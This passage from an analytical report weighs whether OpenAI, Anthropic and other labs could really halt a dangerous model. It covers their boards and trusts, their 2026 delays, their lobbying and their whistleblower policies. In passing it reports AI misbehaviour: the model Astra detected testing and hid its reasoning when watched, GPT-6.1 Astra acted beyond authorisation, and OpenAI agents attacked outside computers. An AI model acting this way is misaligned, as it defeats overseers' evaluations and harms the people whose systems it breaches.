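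The episode was an imperfect test of a safety veto, though. According to OpenAI, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The directors also told the staff very little about their reasons. Employees who rebelled against an unexplained sacking might have accepted a halt if the board had shown them that a model was deceiving its testers. But they would still have stood to lose a lot of money, so a safety body needs to be able to persuade the staff as well as give them orders.

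### OpenAI's new structure

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and received about 26 per cent of its shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. Delaware's statement of no objection contained these:

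- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
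- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

The rule about considering only the mission is unusually strict, because an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh the danger of a release against the profit from it. The committee also became more independent when Altman, who had sat on it since OpenAI created it in May 2024, left that September.

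OpenAI's arrangement still has weaknesses. The conditions let the committee review how OpenAI develops models, but the only power to halt that they spell out is over releases. When the new structure began, every member of the foundation's board except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The foundation's shares in the company also give it a large sum to spend on good causes, and a halt that lowered the company's value would shrink that sum.

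OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, advises the company's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove the leaders' ability to override the group. The Safety and Security Committee could overrule the leaders in turn, but it would have to hear of the disagreement before the release, and its members are outside directors who rely on managers for much of what they know. This protection would be more reliable if the group had to report every override to the committee on the same day.

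The attorneys general are a forum in Bovens's sense, because they can question OpenAI and take it to court. They can also agree to relax the conditions, and Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask for this if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

### What public benefit status requires

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed Anthropic's structure, explains that this allows a board to pursue all three at once. Directors who halt a profitable model therefore have a good defence against stockholders who complain about lost profit.

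The same directors could lawfully release the model. Courts will accept their decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, so members of the public who think the company may kill them can't use this law to stop it. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue need 2 per cent of the shares or 2 million dollars' worth, whichever is less. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders. Willison (2026) notes that the company doesn't have to file the yearly public documents that American non-profits do.

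A public benefit corporation's charter can define its purpose very broadly. Willison found that Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions say "for the long term benefit of humanity". Neither phrase mentions extinction, and a company could argue that almost any successful model served both purposes. A company can also give up its public benefit status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024, a year after it began as a public benefit corporation.

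Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes Anthropic's public benefit status as more important than OpenAI's foundation, and suggests that some investors might pay less for the shares because of it. A lower share price would be a cost to Anthropic, and so some evidence that it takes the risk seriously. But OpenAI's business now has the same status, and its foundation can also replace directors who balance profit and public benefit badly. That power can put pressure on directors to stop a dangerous project, which public benefit status only permits them to do.

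### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave the power to stop a dangerous project to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors. The trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the number of directors it can elect and remove would grow with time and with the money the company raised. In December 2023 the trust elected one of the five directors. Now it can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

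Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't halt a model itself. It also can't dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, according to a spokesperson quoted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trustees would have to find out about the danger, persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and rely on a board majority to order a halt and dismiss the chief executive if he refused. Those directors also have duties to shareholders. The process could take longer than a vote by OpenAI's old board, and a dangerous training run might finish before Anthropic's board acted.

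Anthropic has presented the trust's distance from management as an advantage. TIME reports that during the crisis at OpenAI, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he assured them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. A safeguard that could never cause such a crisis would reassure customers, but it also couldn't stop a determined chief executive.

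The best-known criticism is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch. Anthropic had not published the details of the trust, which the company's stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish. The post argued that the whole point of the trust was to act against people with a lot of money at stake, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything those people disliked. Zach Stein-Perlman later obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the only new information of moderate importance was the size of the vote needed to change the trust.

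Anthropic calls the stockholders' power a failsafe. It regards the trust as an experiment and wanted stockholders to be able to correct it without the trustees' consent, though only by a larger majority as the trust gained power. This precaution is reasonable, because trustees who answer to nobody could become careless or insist on a strategy that increased the danger. Investors with a lawful way to remove a bad trust also have less reason to revolt. Fortune describes a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's and identifies the investors' right to end the trust as the key difference.

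But the investors who hold the failsafe are the people the trust would most need to resist. Requiring a supermajority protects the trust from a few angry investors. It protects the trust much less when a decision, such as a long halt, would cost every investor money.

### What changed when Anthropic prepared to go public

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026. It also released its earlier confidential drafts, which Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares. The first draft left control with the trust. A later draft added a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. The founders can't use it to elect or remove the trust's directors, but it gives them a majority of the vote in elections for the other directors.

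Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it. If they can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's shares. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Public investors can therefore never outvote the founders on these matters, so they can't replace the founders' directors for putting safety ahead of profit. This removes one danger of going public. But this control is poor evidence that the founders care about extinction, because founders who didn't care would want it too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* points out that SpaceX's recent IPO also concentrated power with Musk.

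The founder share may also weaken the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust together with the employees. Employees get votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and the trust's directors tried to intervene.

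Recursive self-improvement is a likely subject for such a dispute. By Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, it is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic had earlier given recursive self-improvement as a reason the world might need to pause. Trustees who wanted to halt a training run for that reason would be opposing the founders' business plan, and perhaps also the employees whose votes could help to overrule them.

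The Straits Times reports that the founders each hold more than 240 million shares but have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. The pledge means they would personally lose less by halting a project. It doesn't remove the financial pressure to continue, because a founder may want the charities to receive as much as possible.

Anthropic's financial obligations would make a halt even harder. It has committed roughly 500 billion dollars to chips and data centres, about 30 times its revenue in the first half of 2026, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it must pay whether or not it uses them. Over 200 billion of that is promised to Amazon and Google. Both own Anthropic shares without ordinary voting rights, but Microsoft showed at OpenAI in 2023 that a partner can defeat a board without having any votes.

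Other parts of the prospectus offer some protection against complaints from investors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes a warning that the company's public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so investors would find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them. The warning is weak evidence that the company would delay or abandon anything, since lawyers put every risk they can think of into a prospectus.

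The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes what happens if the special shares change hands or disappear. If somebody who didn't share the mission acquired the trust's stock, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Once the founders' share has gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would struggle to replace it in a single election, as would anyone trying to remove a careless board.

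The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI safety, though Narasimhan should know something about stopping products that fail their tests. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

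The table compares OpenAI's old board with the two bodies that now come closest to holding a safety veto.

| Question | OpenAI's non-profit board, 2023 | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it halt training or release? | Both | Release; the conditions don't spell out a power to halt training | Neither, except through the directors it elects |
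| Who appoints its members? | The board itself | The foundation's board | The trustees |
| Is there a financial stake? | None for the independent directors | The foundation received about 26 per cent of the company | None for the trustees |
| Who can change or abolish it? | The board, within the law on charities | OpenAI, subject to its agreements with the attorneys general | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
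| Has it used its power? | Yes, but it had to reverse its decision within five days | No publicly known halt | It has elected directors, but there is no publicly known halt |

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have no equivalent of the foundation or the trust. Their safety bodies answer to ordinary corporate management, so executives who want a product to succeed can overrule the people who want to delay it. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google turned it down in 2021. The Future of Life Institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits.

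The one advantage of ordinary management is speed. A chief executive who is worried about a model can stop it the same afternoon, without waiting for trustees to replace directors. But this protection lasts only while he keeps his job and remains worried, and at Google he would also need the parent company's support.

Protecting leaders from shareholders doesn't always help safety. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the company's votes. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted more caution than the company did. Anthropic's founder share would help only if the seven founders were more careful than the shareholders they could outvote.

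The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. These grades are weak evidence of who can stop a project, because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing and only one concerns the company's structure.

### Safeguards and labels

Outsiders need to know what a body can do without the chief executive's help before labels such as "public benefit", "independent" or "safety committee" mean anything. The body should at least be able to see test results directly, hire its own experts, and hear from staff and outside auditors without management's permission. Even an independent committee may lack the information it needs to act if it learns about a dangerous model from the executive who wants to release it.

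Outsiders can also check whether a project continues or stops if the safety committee does nothing. A committee with the power to intervene has to notice the danger, agree about it and then confront the company's leaders. If training couldn't continue past a certain point without the committee's signature, the leaders would have to persuade the committee instead, and the project would stop if the committee was divided or uncertain. A company indifferent to the risk would be reluctant to accept such a rule, so adopting one would be much better evidence of seriousness than creating another committee.

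The power to abolish a safeguard should belong at least partly to someone who gains nothing from abolishing it. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general are better in this respect than Anthropic's arrangement, in which founders and employees with shares can apparently act together against the trust. Anthropic could improve its arrangement by requiring several months' public notice and the approval of a court or regulator before any reduction in the trust's powers.

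Companies can also prepare for the kind of staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's board. They could agree in advance to protect employees' pay during a safety halt, and their contracts with investors and cloud providers could bar those firms from hiring the team to finish the halted project. They could also tell staff beforehand what would trigger a halt, since people are more likely to accept a decision they were expecting.

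A record of small vetoes would be better evidence that a committee can stop a dangerous project than sweeping powers that nobody has tried to use. If the committee had once held back a minor model for two weeks against the wishes of the people selling it, outsiders would know that the committee received the information in time and that the staff obeyed. They still couldn't be sure that the staff would obey if the model were worth a hundred billion dollars.

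## What the organisation gives up: delays, spending and lobbying

A veto is useful only if the company will accept the losses that come with using it. Outsiders can look for that willingness in what a company already gives up, such as sales from a model it holds back, chips and staff it moves to safety work, or freedom it would lose under a law it supports. These sacrifices would be the best evidence of seriousness if an indifferent company had no reason to make them, but companies nearly always have more than one reason.

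Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

### The delays of 2026

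| When | What the company held back | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos from the general public | The model was too dangerous |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | To tighten security and run more safety tests, because its new model Astra was so good at hacking |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | To do safety and security work |
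| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | The model behaved in unauthorised ways |
| November to January | Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended) |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models | Its safeguards against misuse were not yet good enough |

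The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September. The table leaves out one interruption that isn't evidence of seriousness, because Anthropic didn't choose it. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, American export controls made Anthropic halt access to two models on 12 June, and it restored access 19 days later, on 1 July.

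Holding back Mythos is the strongest candidate for a real sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article hostile to Anthropic, reports that Amodei later said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The four-month delay was also longer than a publicity stunt would need. But Anthropic may have lacked the chips to offer a large model to everybody. If that was the reason for the delay, the customers it did admit would have faced tight usage limits, and the wider release would have followed a delivery of chips rather than an improvement in safeguards. The newsletter also reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. That reflects badly on Anthropic's competence, but it doesn't reduce the sales Anthropic lost by waiting.

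OpenAI's August pause looks less impressive because of how it ended. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls the pause expensive and admirable. But by her account, safety testers later found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If a company pauses because it doesn't know whether a model is safe, outsiders should ask what it had learned by the time it resumed.

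In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". There is no reason to doubt that, but OpenAI's agents had by then attacked other organisations' computers, so the company also had lawsuits and regulators to fear. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI at the time as saying it was pausing work "with tool-use (defined broadly)". A model needs tools to break into someone else's system, so a company worried only about being sued might have chosen much the same pause.

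When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that was nearly ready to sell. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns. But business customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions either, so a company indifferent to existential risk might also have dropped it. OpenAI had also just begun to sell the original Astra, so it gave up less than it would have if it had nothing else new to offer.

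WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman also delayed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until 2027, citing safety. A later listing could reduce investor pressure on OpenAI while it works on safeguards, but the weeks after a series of break-ins by its own agents were also a poor time to ask investors for money. The safety explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had said what it must fix before it lists.

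Each of the usual rival explanations fits some of these delays better than others, and each predicts something that an auditor could check.

| Rival explanation | Delays it fits best | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company was short of chips | Mythos; Anthropic's training delay | It had enough chips, and left them idle or gave them to safety work |
| It feared lawsuits | OpenAI's September pause; GPT-6.1 Astra | It also stopped internal work that could not have harmed anyone outside |
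| It feared regulators | OpenAI's August and September pauses | It decided before officials took an interest, or kept going after they lost it |
| It wanted publicity | Anthropic's announcement of 30 November | It had already delayed without telling the public |
| The product was not good enough to sell | GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers who had tried it wanted to buy it |

### Anthropic's six weeks

In November, Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. He promised to extend it if the safety and security work was not going well enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic limited internal use of one model while it continued testing. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the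 release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the separate pause in general releases.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. AI progress has also sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. At that rate, models improve about as much on such tasks in six weeks as they used to in twelve. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

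Sceptics such as Tech Trenches point out that outsiders can't verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The Tech Trenches article also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it published on 26 October, before it sold 81 billion dollars of shares. In its view, Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership.

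The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a company that lies in one can face legal penalties. It also shows that Anthropic had decided on a delay at least five weeks before the essay, so it didn't invent one for publicity. But Anthropic explained the delay in the prospectus as protection against theft of the model's weights, and a company that cared nothing about extinction would also protect its most valuable property. The time spent on alignment is better evidence, although more reliable models also sell better.

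Anthropic may also have given up less than a six-week delay suggests. While it waits, it can use its chips to serve paying customers. It also kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. With a log of chip use in November and December, outsiders could tell whether Anthropic gave up revenue or merely moved the chips to other profitable work. They could also check whether the gap before the next model is longer than usual, since engineers may make up a late start.

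Anthropic's share price offered little evidence of a large loss. It rose about 7 per cent that morning, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the essay.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic also announced an experiment meant to slow recursive self-improvement. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more powerful models. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait.

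The voluntary wait is far less demanding than the law he proposes. If a lab trained four such models a year, a 14-day rule would keep the newest one out of this research for 56 days, a 60-day rule for 240 days, and a 90-day rule for 360. Under the 90-day rule, the lab would nearly always have to work with an older model. Older models can still do much of the research, so the lab would lose only the extra speed the newest model would have added.

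Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as exempt safety research, and that the essay does not say anyone checks the 14-day wait. The wait could not be checked from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the proposed speed limit to Cold War limits on missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. An evaluator inside the company could check the computer logs, though, and publish how many jobs used the new model during the wait and why each was exempt.

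In an essay the same day, OpenAI made a smaller sacrifice by deciding to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though rivals could learn from the figures. It hoped that labs would use the measure to set common limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but it did not say where the first limit should be, so the commitment doesn't yet rule out any particular model.

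### What a safety percentage leaves out

The best-known figure for safety spending is still OpenAI's disputed 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. Anthropic moved technical employees into safety and security work during its six-week delay, but IANS does not report how many. A number would help only if the company also said what it counted as safety.

The table shows an imaginary lab that could honestly claim to spend 20 per cent of its computing power on safety.

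| Work | Share of computing power | Would an indifferent company do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI smarter than people | 2% | Probably not |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 1% | Some, to satisfy the law and customers |
| Protecting the model from thieves | 3% | Yes |
| Developing filters that detect misuse | 5% | Mostly, to avoid scandals and lawsuits |
| Training the chatbot to follow instructions | 9% | Yes, because customers want it |

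All five kinds of work may reduce the risk somewhat, but only the first is much evidence that the lab worries about extinction. The lab could also raise its percentage by dividing by a smaller total. If half its computing power serves customers and it counts only the other half, its 20 per cent becomes 40. An outsider given one of these figures therefore can't tell whether the lab devotes 40 per cent of its research computing to safety, broadly defined, or 2 per cent of all its computing to preventing extinction.

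Counting staff has the same problem, and AI is making it worse. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so ten researchers with plenty of chips may get more done than fifty without them. A company could double its safety staff and still give them too little computing power.

A broad definition of safety would also weaken Anthropic's 14-day rule. If teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably counts as alignment work, the newest model can help with it immediately, and the results may make the next model more powerful. Anthropic could publish one definition and apply it to both its spending and its exemptions. Outsiders would also want to know how many people the company moved, which teams they came from, and whether they went back to product work when the delay ended.

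### Positions on earlier laws

A company that says the danger is too great for any one lab to handle should want laws that bind all the labs. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, including much narrower powers to enforce the law before any harm had happened. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own company, xAI.

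In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047. Anthropic gave up less by supporting SB 53 than it would have by supporting SB 1047, because SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, most of which Anthropic already published. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. A company could reasonably want to avoid fifty different state laws, but the request is more convincing when a strong federal law exists.

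Anthropic took a politically riskier position that spring. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that the company was lobbying Congress against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. This angered Trump administration officials while most technology companies were trying to please them. An indifferent company would have welcomed the proposal, or at least let others oppose it. The lobbying is therefore better evidence of seriousness than the endorsement of SB 53, though Anthropic may also have expected to gain from a reputation for independence.

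Political donations show a similar division. Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than 100 million dollars. It opposes strict state laws on AI and campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The money was Brockman's, not OpenAI's, but it may leave readers unsure whether the donation or the essay he signed in November 2026 better reflects his views. In February 2026, Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is a large political gift, but only about 0.025 per cent of what Anthropic later raised from selling shares.

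### The leaked draft bill

In June 2026, Amodei called for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk. He compared this to inspecting aircraft before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic published a matching policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* also quotes the company as writing that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate".

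The draft bill that Anthropic privately showed to congressional offices was much more cautious. Politico reported on it on 16 October, and the full text leaked three days later. A halt would require the Commerce Secretary's approval, an order from a single court, and an imminent risk of either more than a billion dollars of damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the government would have to explain how and when the model could cause the catastrophe. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew an order after 45 days.

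Under the bill, outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. No other federal body could suspend the model.

The conditions are hardest to satisfy when the danger is uncertain, as existential risk usually is. Wiblin points out that a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the following year might not count as "present or impending", the draft's wording. Even a government that accepted the danger could fail at several points. If the evaluator, the Secretary and the judge each recognised truly dangerous models four times in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would recognise one only about half the time. A single order would also be shorter than the shortest waiting period Amodei proposed six weeks later.

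The draft would also have overridden state laws on safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed the year before.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of offices that wanted to see its published ideas in legal form, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic would like. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law unless it also limited regulation. In his view, federal law should override state law only narrowly, and only in exchange for a stronger national standard.

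Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, partly defended the draft. Quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he calls it "pretty reasonable" and credits Anthropic with proposing more than other labs had. He thought it gave auditors steadier employment and better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before the House of Representatives. But its powers to write new rules and order emergency shutdowns were weaker. He wrote that someone who took safety seriously might still weaken those powers if they distrusted the president who would use them. Anthropic had reason for distrust, because the US government had forced it to suspend its best models in June.

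Mowshowitz concludes the opposite, that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to stop anybody. He also rejects the excuse that the draft was only a starting point. Negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get, but Anthropic asked for less than the FRONTIER Act, which was already a compromise. This argument about the opening position is better than the complaint that Anthropic lobbied in private, which most companies do.

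Amodei's November principles are closer to what he said in June.

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model? | One federal court, at the Commerce Secretary's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| How great must the danger be? | An imminent risk of a specified catastrophe | An "unacceptable" risk |
| What happens to state laws? | Federal law replaces several of them | States may go further in most areas |
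| Must labs wait before new models help build successors? | No; Cimino said the pacing ideas were too new | Yes, for 60 to 90 days |
| Is there a legal text? | Yes, 37 pages | None that Amodei named |

Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may be more ambitious in public than with lawmakers. The next draft it gives to Congress should show which is true. If that draft still requires a court to find imminent danger, outsiders should treat the October text as Anthropic's real position. If the draft lets an agency block training for unacceptable risk, Anthropic will have accepted a power that the government could use against it first.

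### Would the rules protect the companies that propose them?

Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules that end up serving the industry they were meant to control. *The New Indian Express* cites George Stigler, who argued about 50 years ago that an industry usually acquires its own regulation. In 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) disagreed, writing that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". Both could be partly right, because a sincere company can still favour rules that happen to suit it.

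The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) makes the usual argument that large firms can absorb the cost of rules more easily than new competitors. Anthropic's framework would exempt most start-ups. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers only developers that train very large models and either earn more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend more than a billion on AI research. A growing company that has just passed these thresholds would still have to comply. If the rules cost every lab 50 million dollars a year, a lab with 500 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of its revenue on them, while Anthropic, which earned roughly 17 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, would spend less than 0.2 per cent.

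Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the proposed outside evaluators belong to a network of people with financial and family ties to Anthropic. Close ties would be a good reason to stop an evaluator from assessing Anthropic, but not to abandon outside evaluation. A law could require evaluators to disclose their funding and forbid companies from choosing their own evaluators.

The capture charge is easier to test one rule at a time, by asking whom each rule would hurt most.

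| Rule | Who would bear most of the cost | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports and outside tests | Companies just above the size limit | In favour, and it already does much of this |
| Controls on selling chips to China | Chinese labs and the firms that sell the chips | In favour |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help build successors | Labs that rely most on their newest model for research | In favour, but without a legal text |
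| Full liability for harm caused by carelessness | Labs with the most users and the most powerful models | In favour of keeping existing law |
| A state power to halt training | The largest labs, especially in California | Apparently against in October, unclear since |

Anthropic's support for the first two rules is weak evidence of seriousness, because they would burden its competitors more than itself. The waiting period is a better test, because Anthropic would lose more from it than a lab whose researchers still do most of the work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. A wait could still help the lab in front by making it harder for others to catch up. Anthropic could remove that advantage by proposing a longer wait for whichever lab has the most capable model, even when that lab is Anthropic.

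## Checks by staff and outside inspectors

Hundreds of people inside a lab can tell when it starts a training run or how many chips its safety researchers get, but outsiders can't. Outsiders can check the lab's claims about these things if someone who sees the facts is free to report them and doesn't depend on the lab for money, work or future access. Employees know where to look, but the lab pays them. Outside inspectors usually depend on the lab less, though they still need it to let them in and show them around.

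### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

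Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements that month. Altman later said the change would help employees to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

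The threat did harm even if OpenAI never carried it out. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could not take a former employee's silence as a sign of contentment, because it might have come from fear. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

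In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signatories then at OpenAI signed anonymously. The group asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

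They also explained why ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them. Those laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. An engineer who believed her employer was about to train an uncontrollable model would have had no offence to report.

### What a convincing policy contains

A company should publish its whistleblowing policy so that outsiders can read it and employees can quote it to their managers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company in its index that had published its full policy. OpenAI did so only after the scandal over its exit agreements, so this is weaker evidence of seriousness than publishing it before the scandal would have been.

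The policy also has to cover catastrophic risk explicitly, including dangers that don't involve breaking the law. It should let staff take complaints to somebody outside the company, such as a regulator, because a complaint about the chief executive is of little use if it goes to people who report to him. It should also forbid retaliation, including dismissal, threats to equity and bad references.

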